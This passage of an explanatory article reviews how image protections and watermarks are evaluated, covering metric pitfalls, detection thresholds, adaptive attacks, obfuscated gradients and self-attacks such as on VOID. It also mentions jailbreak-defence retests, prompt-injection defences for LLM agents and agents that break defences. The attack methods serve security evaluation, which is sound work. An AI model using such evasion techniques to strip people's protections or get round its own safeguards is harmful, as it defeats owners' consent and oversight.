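$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Researchers use FID to measure both how visible a protection is and how well it works. Peng and colleagues list it among the measures of visibility, where a low value between the original and protected photos is good. But when FID is used to evaluate the images that a model generates after training on protected photos, a high value is good because it means the model learned badly.

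FID also depends on how many images are in each set. Jia and colleagues pooled the images of everyone in a collection and compared 200 clean photos with 1,000 generated ones. Earlier work, including the DisDiff paper, computed FID separately for each person. Jia and colleagues say pooling gives consistently lower values and is more reliable, because larger samples reduce the statistical error. When they recomputed the VGGFace2 scores person by person, DLADiff's score rose from 194.0 to 314.4.

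The ranking also changed. DisDiff had the second-highest pooled FID on VGGFace2 for the prompt "a photo of sks person" but the lowest person-by-person FID. The prompts may account for some of this change, because the person-by-person scores aren't broken down by prompt and DisDiff also had the lowest pooled FID for the "dslr portrait" prompt.

Jia and colleagues have a good statistical reason for pooling photos across people. Four photos of one person can show variation in at most three of the 2,048 directions, far too few to estimate a covariance. But they don't discuss a drawback of pooling. If a model gave every person someone else's face from the same collection, the pooled FID would stay exactly the same, even though the model had reproduced nobody's identity correctly.

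The PDM comparison also pools the generated images, but its reference set is about 5,000 clean images of other people or by other artists. It therefore measures whether the outputs look like normal portraits or paintings, not whether they resemble the protected subject.

Comparing raw FID values across papers can therefore lead to absurd conclusions. On VGGFace2, DLADiff's pooled score of 194.0 was the best in its comparison for the main prompt. Ye and colleagues report 199.9 on the same dataset for models trained on unprotected photos. Comparing these scores directly would imply that DLADiff was worse than no protection.

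### CLIP, face matching and human judges

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and researchers use it to measure whether two pictures are alike. *Glaze* uses it to check whether an imitation still falls into the artist's genre. With Stable Diffusion, the CLIP results mostly matched artists' own judgments of whether the imitation had succeeded. With DALL·E-mega, a weaker model, artists judged that imitations of current artists failed 31.9% of the time even without protection, while the CLIP test flagged a change of genre in only 6.4% of the images. Artists count a badly made imitation as a failure, but the genre test doesn't measure quality.

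CLIP similarity also mixes style with subject matter. In the PDM comparison, it appears alongside CSD, a measure designed for style. AdvDM lowered CSD from 0.379 to 0.359, suggesting slight protection, but raised CLIP similarity from 0.774 to 0.781, suggesting none. Hönig and colleagues considered automated measures of this kind too unreliable for judging style imitation and relied only on human comparisons.

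For faces, the usual measure is identity similarity, which is the cosine similarity between a recognition network's embeddings of the generated face and the real one. It can be computed only for outputs in which a face is detected. If a protection turned nine outputs out of ten into noise and left the tenth a perfect likeness, the average over detected faces would show no protection, so the PDM face score also counts how many outputs contain a face.

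Human raters may judge something different from what an identity-match score measures. Jia and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the visual quality of generated faces from 1 (unrecognisable or frightening) to 5 (as good as faces generated from clean photos). On VGGFace2, the volunteers gave DisDiff 1.83 and Mist 2.55, so DisDiff spoiled the pictures more. But the identity match was 0.362 for DisDiff and 0.268 for Mist, so DisDiff's pictures were closer to the real person. Someone worried about fake photos in circulation may care most about picture quality, whereas someone worried about being recognised should care about the identity match.

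### Eight protections in one pipeline

Ye and colleagues removed many of these differences by running eight protections through the same process. They used 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 artists from WikiArt, and protected four images for each. They tested every method with the same four budgets (4, 8, 12 and 16/255), step size and DreamBooth training, and otherwise kept its default settings. ASPL and FSGM are two versions of Anti-DreamBooth. The table shows FID for the generated images, where a higher value means stronger protection.

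| Protection | Faces at 4/255 | Faces at 16/255 | Faces, overall | Artworks, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 269.8 | 403.4 | 344.2 | 379.5 |
| ASPL | 289.0 | 416.7 | 356.4 | 393.3 |
| FSGM | 279.6 | 362.4 | 328.9 | 379.0 |
| MetaCloak | 274.5 | 448.9 | 381.3 | 395.5 |
| Mist | 284.9 | 438.8 | 379.1 | 410.6 |
| PhotoGuard | 265.9 | 422.4 | 362.6 | 405.8 |
| SDS | 277.2 | 442.5 | 374.7 | 413.5 |
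| SimAC | 323.9 | 392.9 | 362.5 | 409.9 |

MetaCloak ranks first on faces but fifth on artworks, where SDS ranks first. ASPL, AdvDM and FSGM are the bottom three on both, so the type of image changes the order only among the methods above them.

The perturbation budget has a larger effect. On faces, SimAC ranks first at 4/255 but seventh at 16/255, while MetaCloak rises from sixth to first. Differences in visibility explain at most part of this. At 4/255, SimAC changed the photos more noticeably than MetaCloak, with an LPIPS of 0.089 against 0.064. But ASPL and FSGM changed them more noticeably still, with an LPIPS of about 0.12, and had much lower FID than SimAC.

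It is also unclear how much protection the smallest budget, 4/255, gives. For unprotected faces, Ye and colleagues report an FID of 199.9 in the overall comparison and 283.1 in the breakdown by budget. At 4/255, all eight methods had an effect relative to the first figure, but five had none relative to the second.

Even within this one pipeline, the choice of metric can reverse a method's ranking. BRISQUE and LIQE both estimate image quality without comparing the image to an original. On faces, PhotoGuard was the most damaging of the eight methods by BRISQUE and the least damaging by LIQE. Outputs after FSGM also had a better BRISQUE score than those from unprotected photos (−3.2 against 9.8, where lower is better), but a clearly worse LIQE score.

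Ye and colleagues conclude that none of the eight methods they compared is best across all metrics and budgets. They measured visibility and effect on DreamBooth but didn't test purification, so their comparison can't show which method would best withstand attempts to remove it.

### Why 80% can beat 90% for a watermark

Watermark papers often report bit accuracy, which seems easier to compare because it is always a percentage. But its meaning depends on the length of the message. Suppose the detector knows which $n$-bit message to expect and accepts an image if at least $k$ bits match. If each bit read from an unmarked image is an independent coin toss, the false-positive rate is

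$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

For a 32-bit message and a false-positive rate of at most one in a million, $k$ must be at least 30. Requiring 30 matches gives a rate of about 0.12 in a million, while requiring 29 gives 1.3 in a million. For a 100-bit message, 74 matches are enough, with a rate of 0.83 in a million. Detection therefore requires 94% of the bits to match in the shorter message but only 74% in the longer one. The share of bits that match by chance tends to be closer to 50% in a longer message, so a moderate excess over 50% is stronger evidence of a watermark.

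Now suppose an attack damages two watermarks. The detector still reads each bit of the 32-bit message correctly 90% of the time, and each bit of the 100-bit message 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it detects the following shares of marked images.

| Watermark after the attack | One false positive in 1,000 | One false positive in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, 90% bit accuracy | 96% (needs 26 matches) | 37% (needs 30 matches) |
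| 100 bits, 80% bit accuracy | Over 99.9% (needs 66 matches) | 94% (needs 74 matches) |

The watermark with the lower bit accuracy is the more detectable one at both settings. Detectability here is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. A researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, uses unmarked images to set the matching threshold, and then counts how many marked images pass it after the attack. Researchers can use this rate to compare schemes with messages of different lengths, or with no message at all.

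Average bit accuracy can also hide how errors are distributed across images. Suppose a 32-bit watermark averages 75% bit accuracy after an attack. If every bit in every image has a 25% chance of being wrong, the detector finds fewer than 1% of the images at the stricter setting. If half the images keep all their bits and the other half give random bits, the average is still 75%, but the detector finds half of all the images.

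The right false-positive rate depends on the use. If a platform checks a billion unmarked images, a rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly flag about a million of them, and a rate of one in a million would flag about 1,000. False positives also increase with the number of messages a detector checks for. If a company gives each of a million users a different 32-bit message and counts any match of 30 bits or more, up to 12% of unmarked images could match some user's message.

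All of this assumes that unmarked images produce fair, independent bits. A neural detector doesn't guarantee that, so researchers have to check the false alarm rate on real images. With 10,000 unmarked photos, a rate of one in 1,000 should produce about ten false alarms, enough for a rough check. To support a claim of one in a million with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about three million unmarked photos with no false alarms.

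## What is an adaptive attack, and why does a test without one prove little?

Even a well-chosen detection rate describes only the attacks that the researchers ran. If they tried compression and cropping, their result doesn't cover someone who reads the paper and looks for a way around the scheme. Testing that case takes an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. This attacker is limited only by the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack that takes the change into account.

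Unlike an adaptive attack, routine processing isn't meant to remove a signal. Off-the-shelf purification is, but its developers didn't design it for the scheme under test. One such purifier, EditorClean, undid most of the effect of six editing protections, so an attack doesn't have to be adaptive to be strong. An adaptive attack can also be weak if its designer misunderstands the scheme.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) uses "adaptive" in a second sense, for attacks that adjust while interacting with a system, and calls attacks designed around a known defence "adapted". An attack that chooses each query to a watermark detector based on the last answer is adaptive in the paper's sense, even if its designer knows nothing about that watermark.

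### What the attacker knows

The table lists six levels of knowledge, with a typical test for each and what a scheme demonstrates by passing it.

| What the attacker knows or has | Typical test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the protection | Compression, resizing, an ordinary edit | The scheme withstands everyday handling |
| That some protection may be present | A general-purpose purifier | It withstands tools made for other purposes |
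| The algorithm | An attack designed from the published description | It withstands at least one attack by a reader of the paper |
| The tool itself | An attack that uses images from before and after protection | Releasing the tool hasn't made this attack succeed |
| The detector's answers | Repeated attempts guided by those answers | The detector withstands this number of queries |
| The secret key | Removal or forgery using the key | Most watermarks make no claim here |

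Some of these levels can't be ranked against each other. For example, an attacker may be able to run a watermarking tool but not query its detector, or the reverse. In *SoK*, a formal study of attackers' knowledge, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) handle such cases with a partial order. One piece of information ranks above another if an attacker can efficiently work out the second from the first. A classifier's scores rank above its final label, for example, because the label is the class with the highest score. When neither piece ranks above the other, an attacker who has both is a separate, stronger case.

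Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish an attacker who knows a defence's algorithm and parameters, one who knows only the algorithm, and one who has only a list of candidates that includes the real defence. They also gathered 83 recent papers on attacks against image classifiers and found that none used any information about a defence. Those papers mostly aim for attacks that work in general, so the omission isn't a fault. But a developer who borrows such an attack to test a new protection is testing against an attacker who doesn't know the protection exists.

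Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, which holds that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, applies the same principle. It allows a defender to keep some secrets, as long as the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. The defence can also use fresh randomness each time it runs, as long as the test assumes the attacker knows how the defender generates it.

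Most protective perturbations have no key, and attackers can download any tool that is available to the public, so the claim has to survive at least the first four levels. Watermarks do have keys, but they only partly meet the condition that secrets be replaceable. If a key leaks, the owner can use a new one for future images, but every image already released still carries the old mark.

### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

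Let $P(s,a)$ be the share of images on which scheme $s$ still works after attack $a$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. The robustness of the scheme is its result against the best of those attacks, which can't be higher than its result against any particular one, $a_0$:

$$P^*(s) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P(s,a) \;\le\; P(s,a_0).$$

A published survival rate of 90% therefore means that the true rate is 90% or less. If a scheme keeps working on only 5% of images after JPEG compression, that is enough to show it is weak, but a high survival rate doesn't show that a scheme would withstand a stronger attack.

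The inequality also affects rankings. Suppose two schemes, A and B, have the following survival rates on the same images.

| Attack | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 90% | 80% |
| General-purpose purifier | 70% | 60% |
| Attack designed for A | 5% | 75% |
| Attack designed for B | 65% | 50% |
| Lowest result so far | 5% | 50% |

A paper that ran only the first two tests would rank A ten points ahead in both. That ranking would mislead even though both schemes were tested with the same images, budget and metric. The attack designed for A does little to B, so using an adaptive attack from another paper is no substitute for designing one for the scheme being tested.

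Even the complete table doesn't prove that B is better. A survives on at most 5% of images, but a better attack on B might reduce its 50% to zero. To be certain that B outranks A, a researcher would need a mathematical proof that B's survival rate can't fall below some minimum higher than A's lowest measured result. No number of failed attacks can establish that minimum. Without a proof, a thorough adaptive attack brings the measured rate closer to the true one, because it searches where the scheme is most likely to be weak.

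A real example of the ranking problem comes from work on privacy. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) concerns attackers who try to infer what data went into a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model. The measure is AUC, where 0.5 means that the attacker is guessing. Removing selected tokens reduced a naive attacker's AUC to 0.548, which looks like near-complete protection. An attacker who knew about the removal reached 0.694. Another defence, which prunes rare tokens, held the best adaptive attack to about 0.591 at its strongest setting. Comparing 0.548 with 0.591 would favour token removal, but when both defences face informed attackers, heavy pruning is clearly better. (It also cost roughly 115,000 tokens.)

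A further gap opens when researchers average results before choosing the worst attack. Suppose one attack defeats the protection on half the photos and another defeats it on the other half. Each attack has a survival rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on every photo defeats them all. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best attack for each image before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} P_i(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i(s,a),$$

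where $P_i$ is 1 if the protection on image $i$ survives and 0 if it fails. For image protections, this is only fair if the attacker can tell when an attack has worked. Someone editing a photo can look at the result. Someone removing a watermark often can't, unless they can query the detector.

### How research on adversarial examples learned this

The clearest evidence for adaptive testing comes from attempts to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Unlike someone using protective perturbations, the defender here wants the model to work. But in both cases, a reader has to decide what a defence's reported success against some attacks implies about others.

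In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors for such images against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector is present, a limited-knowledge attacker knows how it works but not its trained parameters, and a perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about it. If the zero-knowledge attacker succeeds, the detector has failed and the other tests are unnecessary.

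Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. One that did not was a network by Grosse and colleagues with an extra output class for altered images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images made by an unaware attacker. With full knowledge of the detector, Carlini and Wagner evaded it every time, and the average size of the change needed rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added very little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way to set up an informed attack often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

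Athalye and colleagues explained one reason why non-adaptive attacks fail, which they call obfuscated gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error. Some defences remove or distort this gradient, which stops these attacks without making the classifier any more reliable.

A classifier with three pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose it rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth and recognises a face whenever

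$$3x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3 > 0 .$$

The photo $(0.52,\ 0.48,\ 0.31)$ rounds to $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$ and scores 0.2, so the classifier reports a face. A standard attack measures how the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Moving the first pixel from 0.52 to 0.521 has no effect because it still rounds to 0.5. The same is true of the other pixels, so the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the photo unchanged.

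An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when deciding which way to change each pixel. The formula shows that lowering the first pixel and raising the other two reduces the score. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the photo becomes $(0.42,\ 0.58,\ 0.41)$, which rounds to $(0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.4)$ and scores −0.4, so the classifier no longer reports a face. Without rounding, the same change would have moved the score from 0.29 to −0.31, so the rounding only stopped the test from working and did not protect the photo.

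Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate form of rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack, then reduced accuracy to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding to work out how to change each image. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier worse, apparently because its developers had trained it against an attack that was too weak.

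The original results contained a warning sign. Altered images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the attack with full access to the defence managed. More access shouldn't make an attacker less successful, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack, including that it doesn't improve with a larger budget or that it still fails when there is no limit on the change. The last check suits watermarks well, because a removal attack should succeed if it can change every pixel completely.

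Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against fully informed attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and of these, six failed completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't reduce the robustness claimed for either.

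By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from close to none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these evaluations were adequate. They selected thirteen defences from three major conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen below the claimed level. Because they chose for variety, the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. But they reported every defence they initially selected, so they didn't include only the ones that broke.

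The successful attacks needed no new techniques. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting it, or had combined many components into an attack too complicated to work. The successful attacks were consistently simpler. In some cases, the original attack tried to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the classifier, so even a perfect search would have failed. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply to the first message.

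### How far practice has changed

The number of broken defences kept growing. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, refer to more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, while *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that over fifty have been bypassed. Adversarial training is still the main empirical success. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it remains robust in tests but scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

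Recent assessments are more pessimistic about newer areas. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences for language models and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success near zero. They consider adaptive testing in that field worse than it was in image classification a decade earlier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case and add that many evaluations in image classification still lack rigour. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* expects the amount of computing needed to attack large models to put many researchers off, which could make independent retests rarer.

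Some developers now test against informed attackers. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) proposes a way for the owner of an image generator to recognise its outputs, and includes a test, in an appendix, against an attacker who knows the method. When this attacker could change pixel values by up to 2/255, the best version still detected 49.3% of images from one dataset and 51.1% from another. Those figures are more informative than a near-perfect score against compression.

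An adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a good test. In *AgentDyn* (2026), hand-designed attacks on three then-current language models succeeded 2.1% to 5.6% of the time, only slightly more often than generic attacks. The paper attributes this to weak attacks, but robust models could also explain it, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the success rates alone. An evaluation can also go wrong in ways that no attack would reveal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a safeguard whose apparent benefit appeared or vanished depending on the text in one of its internal fields during scoring, even though the attacks stayed the same.

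### Why protectors are worse off than other defenders

When someone breaks a classifier's defence, its owner can install a new one and force attackers to start again, but a person can't replace the protection on a photo they have already posted. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this argument about face cloaks such as Fawkes in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. The user perturbs a photo once and a scraper keeps a copy, so the perturbation has to fool every future model, including those trained specifically to resist it. The scraper doesn't even need to know about the cloak, because it can keep the photos until ordinary progress in computer vision makes the cloak ineffective.

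In the notation used above, let $\mathcal{A}_t$ be the set of attacks that exist at time $t$. People rarely forget an attack once they know it, so this set grows. For a released photo, whose perturbation is fixed,

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{t+1}} P(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{t}} P(s,a).$$

Once a protected image is released, its protection can stay the same or get worse, but it can't improve. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because only the attacker can keep adapting. Zhang and colleagues argue that because the protection is fixed at release, its success against uninformed attackers reveals little about how it will do against informed ones.

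Watermark owners can retrain a detector or lower its threshold after an attack becomes known, but they can't strengthen the signal in copies already circulating.

A protector could try to anticipate the attack instead. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) tested this by including the attacker's own denoising model in the process that computes the protection. For UnGANable, a cloak against face manipulation, the researchers used this method to protect 17 images again after the removal attack had succeeded on them. The new protection survived the attack on only 17% of them, about three images. For SIREN, which marks images to reveal whether someone trained on them, detection still fell from 99% to zero. The UnGANable sample is tiny, and a better method might do more with the same information. But these protectors knew exactly which model the attacker would use, which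 a real protector would have to guess.

### Is the worst case too unlikely to matter?

Most people who misuse a photo aren't security researchers and will just try an edit in whatever app they have, so a protection that stops them is valuable. On this view, worst-case testing measures protection against an attacker the typical user will never face.

A test against unaware attackers is more informative for some kinds of harm than for others. Suppose a protection works 90% of the time against unaware attackers and 5% of the time against informed ones, and 1% of attackers are informed. Against a single random attacker, it works 89% of the time, almost as well as the simple test suggests. That average is a reasonable guide when harm adds up gradually over many careless uses. But if 100 people independently try to misuse the photo, the chance that at least one of them is informed is $1 - 0.99^{100}$,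 or about 63%, so the rare informed attacker matters most when a single fake can do the damage.

The 1% is also likely to grow. Once someone has released an effective attack as a program, users who know nothing about the protection can run it. Some uses also involve few people but many images. If a company adopts an informed method for cleaning its training data, this affects every protected image it has collected.

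Tests with unaware attackers can still support a useful claim if the paper limits that claim to such attackers. For broader claims, Athalye and colleagues say the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and how it was trained, and be able to query it.

### Can anyone standardise an adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. A critic could reply that a test with no fixed content isn't a test. One team might spend an afternoon on an attack and another six months, and both would report an "adaptive evaluation".

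But researchers can leave the choice of attack open and still fix the test conditions, by stating what the attacker knows, how many queries and how much computing time are available, and how much the attack may damage the image. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), from research on software agents, sets out such a procedure. It names the defences to test, assumes an attacker who knows the rules they enforce, specifies the measurements and states in advance what each possible outcome would mean.

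Tests can be more standardised when the problem is narrow. For example, if an attacker may only change pixels within a fixed limit, a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack can expose many exaggerated claims without being tailored to each defence. Rando and colleagues defend the use of such restricted problems because a scheme that fails the simple version will also fail the real one, although a scheme that passes may still fail the real one.

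Attacks have also become more automated since 2020. Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the paper and code for 51 implementations of image defences and asked them to produce images that defeat each one. In March 2025, the best agent succeeded on 21% of the defences. Another agent broke 75% of a set of simplified versions written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones, which suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Giving the agents a published attack on the defence didn't significantly help. *Claudini* (2026) reported that an automated search by language-model agents had found attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods. It proposes that every new defence should have to withstand at least this kind of search. This would give every scheme the same minimum test, but a search that finds no attack would still give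 only an upper bound on the scheme's robustness.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Athalye and colleagues reject the argument that a classifier defence is good enough if it slows attackers down, which could also be made for an image protection that takes an hour per photo to break. If attacks succeed equally often against two defences but take one second against the first and ten against the second, they consider the second no more robust. Developers also tend to overestimate how much computation an attack needs. One team in their study randomly resized and padded images before classifying them, reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to zero. Nasr and colleagues accept computation as a barrier only when, as in cryptography, breaking the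 system would take more than current technology can provide, which excludes defences that can be broken in a few days on rented processors.

For image protections, the answer depends on whether attackers can share the computation. Suppose it takes 1,000 processor-hours to train a purifier. Spread over a million photos, that is 3.6 seconds each, and anyone who downloads the purifier can skip the training. If the attack instead required ten minutes of fresh computation for every photo, a million photos would take a single processor 19 years. That would hinder a scraper, but hardly someone with a grudge who wants to edit one photo. A developer who relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation should therefore report the one-off processor time and the processor time per image separately, along with the protection's survival rate against an attacker who spends both.

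## How rare are adaptive attacks, and what gets counted as one?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation is the exception across the five families of protection they survey. But one of their tables seems to contradict this, because it labels more than half of the safeguards against generative misuse "adaptive" (18 of 34). It labels another 9 "routine" (tested with operations such as compression) and 7 "static" (tested with no manipulation). Most of the contradiction arises because "adaptive" covers a wide range of tests.

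### What the labels add up to

Zhang and colleagues call a countermeasure adaptive if it targets the protection, and they include purification, adapted training, and removing or forging the signal. Their labels vary by family of protection. For unlearnable examples, they separate resistance to purification from resistance to changes in training. For provenance methods (watermarks and other signals that trace images, datasets or models), they separate removal and forgery from "model adaptation", such as fine-tuning a copied model.

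It isn't clear whether adapted training should count as an adaptive attack, because someone may fine-tune a model or choose a training method for reasons unrelated to a protection. The table therefore gives two totals, both based on the survey's labels. The narrow total excludes adapted training wherever the survey labels it separately.

| Family | Methods | Adaptive, narrow count | Adaptive, broad count |
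|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | 48 | 3 (6%) | 14 (29%) |
| Safeguards against generative misuse | 34 | 18 (53%) | 18 (53%) |
| Adversarial CAPTCHAs | 16 | 5 (31%) | 5 (31%) |
| Provenance | 32 | 17 (53%) | 26 (81%) |
| Total | 130 | 43 (33%) | 63 (48%) |

Adaptive attacks can fairly be called the exception for unlearnable examples and CAPTCHAs, but not for the other two families on either count. The overall answer also depends on whether CAPTCHAs are included. They don't protect anyone's photos, and dropping them raises the broad total to 58 of 114, or 51%.

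Adaptive attacks can't be counted in the fifth family, 43 filters against face recognition, because its labels describe the filters rather than the attackers. Six filters are labeled "content-adaptive", but the term means that the filter's perturbation adjusts to the picture.

The labels for unlearnable examples have a milder version of the same problem, because they describe what a method resists rather than how it was tested. Huang and colleagues tested the original unlearnable examples against common ways of filtering data, but the method is labelled "non-adaptive". Another 15 of the 48 methods protect images against fine-tuning or imitation by generative models, and only 2 of those 15 have a purification label, compared with 18 of the 34 generative safeguards, which face similar models and purifiers. Practice may differ that much between the two groups, or the labellers may have applied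 different rules.

Adaptive testing may be becoming more common. None of the three generative safeguards dated 2023 or 2024 has the adaptive label, compared with 18 of the 31 dated 2025 or 2026. Three is a tiny sample, but the later figure shows that researchers in this area now commonly run some test meant to remove the protection.

### From a removal test to an attack on the scheme

Running a ready-made purifier is enough for the survey's label, but the stricter standard requires an attack built for the particular scheme.

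Even the looser rule is hard to apply consistently. Zhang and colleagues label one image CAPTCHA, DAC, adaptive and another, zxCAPTCHA, routine, though they describe the two in nearly the same terms: each CAPTCHA's developers tested several recognition networks and several kinds of defensive preprocessing. The original experiments may justify the difference, but the survey's descriptions don't explain it.

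Zhang and colleagues also warn that a protection can be labelled adaptive even if it failed the test. Targeted Ensemble Defense, one of the 18 safeguards they labelled adaptive, lost protection under purification in its developers' own experiments. The label also does not predict the result when someone else runs the test. In the EditorClean experiment described earlier, AdvPaint (labelled adaptive) lost nearly all its effect, while PhotoGuard (labelled static) kept more of its effect than any other protection.

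The survey's tables don't show how many of the 130 methods have faced an attack built for them, because they don't record who designed an attack, what the designer knew or how much effort went into it. The survey's text describes a few candidates. DORMANT, which protects photos against animation, tested fine-tuning by an attacker who knew about the defence. Adapter Shield, which lets authorised users unlock an image, tested its authentication against random passwords, which Zhang and colleagues call limited evidence. Next-Gen CAPTCHAs tested its puzzles against a solver with hints about each family of puzzle. These three are a minimum for the strict count, and the true number could be much higher, since the survey gives most methods only a phrase or two.

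Zhang and colleagues put their conclusion more carefully in their abstract, where they write that most protections face mainly "static or weakly adaptive adversaries". This fits the 18 of 34 if a ready-made purifier counts as weakly adaptive. The conclusion is probably right, but nobody can work out a percentage for it from these tables.

### VOID, attacked by its own developers

In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attack on their own protection, so the paper is a useful example of the stricter kind of test.

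VOID is a perturbation that protects images against both editing and fine-tuning. The encoder of a latent diffusion model produces a mean and a variance for each number in the latent, and the model samples the number from that distribution. Most earlier protections are designed to shift the mean. Qiu and colleagues measured five encoders and found the variance about eight times as sensitive as the mean to changes in the image, so VOID inflates the variance until the latent is mostly noise. It also weakens the signal that steers the denoiser toward the prompt. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the resulting images had an average FID of 365 (higher means more disruption), compared with 113 for the best of 24 earlier protections.

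Their tests included IMPRESS and other purifiers, which would already qualify as adaptive in the survey. But Qiu and colleagues pointed out that earlier adaptive tests in this area mostly retrained the denoiser, which is close to what ordinary fine-tuning does. Their own attacker knows how VOID works and also retrains the encoder, so that the editor learns to handle protected images. A second version of the attack adds a penalty on the inflated variance that VOID depends on.

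| Editor | Attack | FID of edits | Memory | Time on one A100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (the protector's surrogate) | Retraining | 247 | 78.5 GB | 2.13 hours |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Retraining with penalty | 219 | 78.7 GB | 1.68 hours |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Retraining | 199 | 79.1 GB | 2.44 hours |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Retraining with penalty | 176 | 79.4 GB | 1.92 hours |

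Without the attack, edits on the same dataset scored roughly 300 to 320 on both versions, so the attack weakened VOID but did not defeat it. Even the lowest score under attack, 176, is higher than the 104 to 141 that Smooth, the strongest earlier protection against editing, scored on these two models with no countermeasure. Qiu and colleagues report that the edited pictures were still severely blurred, and conclude that the attack takes substantial resources and still fails to produce a usable imitation.

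Adding the penalty made the attack more effective and faster on each model, so knowing the mechanism helped. The attack also worked better on version 2.1 than on 1.5, although the two had been equally well protected before it. A transfer test without an informed attacker would not have shown that difference.

It is much weaker evidence that VOID withstands informed attackers in general. In Qiu and colleagues' other tests on this dataset, simply smoothing the photos lowered the FID of edits to between 162 and 196. DiffShortcut, a countermeasure from earlier work, lowered it to between 113 and 131. Both ranges are mostly or entirely below the scores the purpose-built attack reached on version 1.5. The settings may differ, and a lower FID doesn't guarantee a usable picture. But an informed attacker can also smooth a photo, so the purpose-built attack probably wasn't the strongest available.

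The comparison with those other countermeasures also needs checking. The two rival protections' six FID scores under added noise are all exactly 10.00 lower than the scores Qiu and colleagues report without any countermeasure. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce that pattern.

The two hours of computing are also a weak barrier if the retrained editor works on other people's protected photos, because attackers could then share it. Qiu and colleagues themselves say future adaptive attacks may weaken VOID.

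Developers are in some ways the best people to design an adaptive attack on their own scheme, because they know where it is fragile. But when an attack stalls, as this one did for more than 70 training steps, they have less reason than a rival to find out why.

### Text protections that nearly always succeed

The pattern extends beyond images. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of protections for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents in an external collection before it answers. These protections are meant, for example, to stop the system from leaking those documents or trusting ones that an attacker has planted. All but eight of the studies deal only with text.

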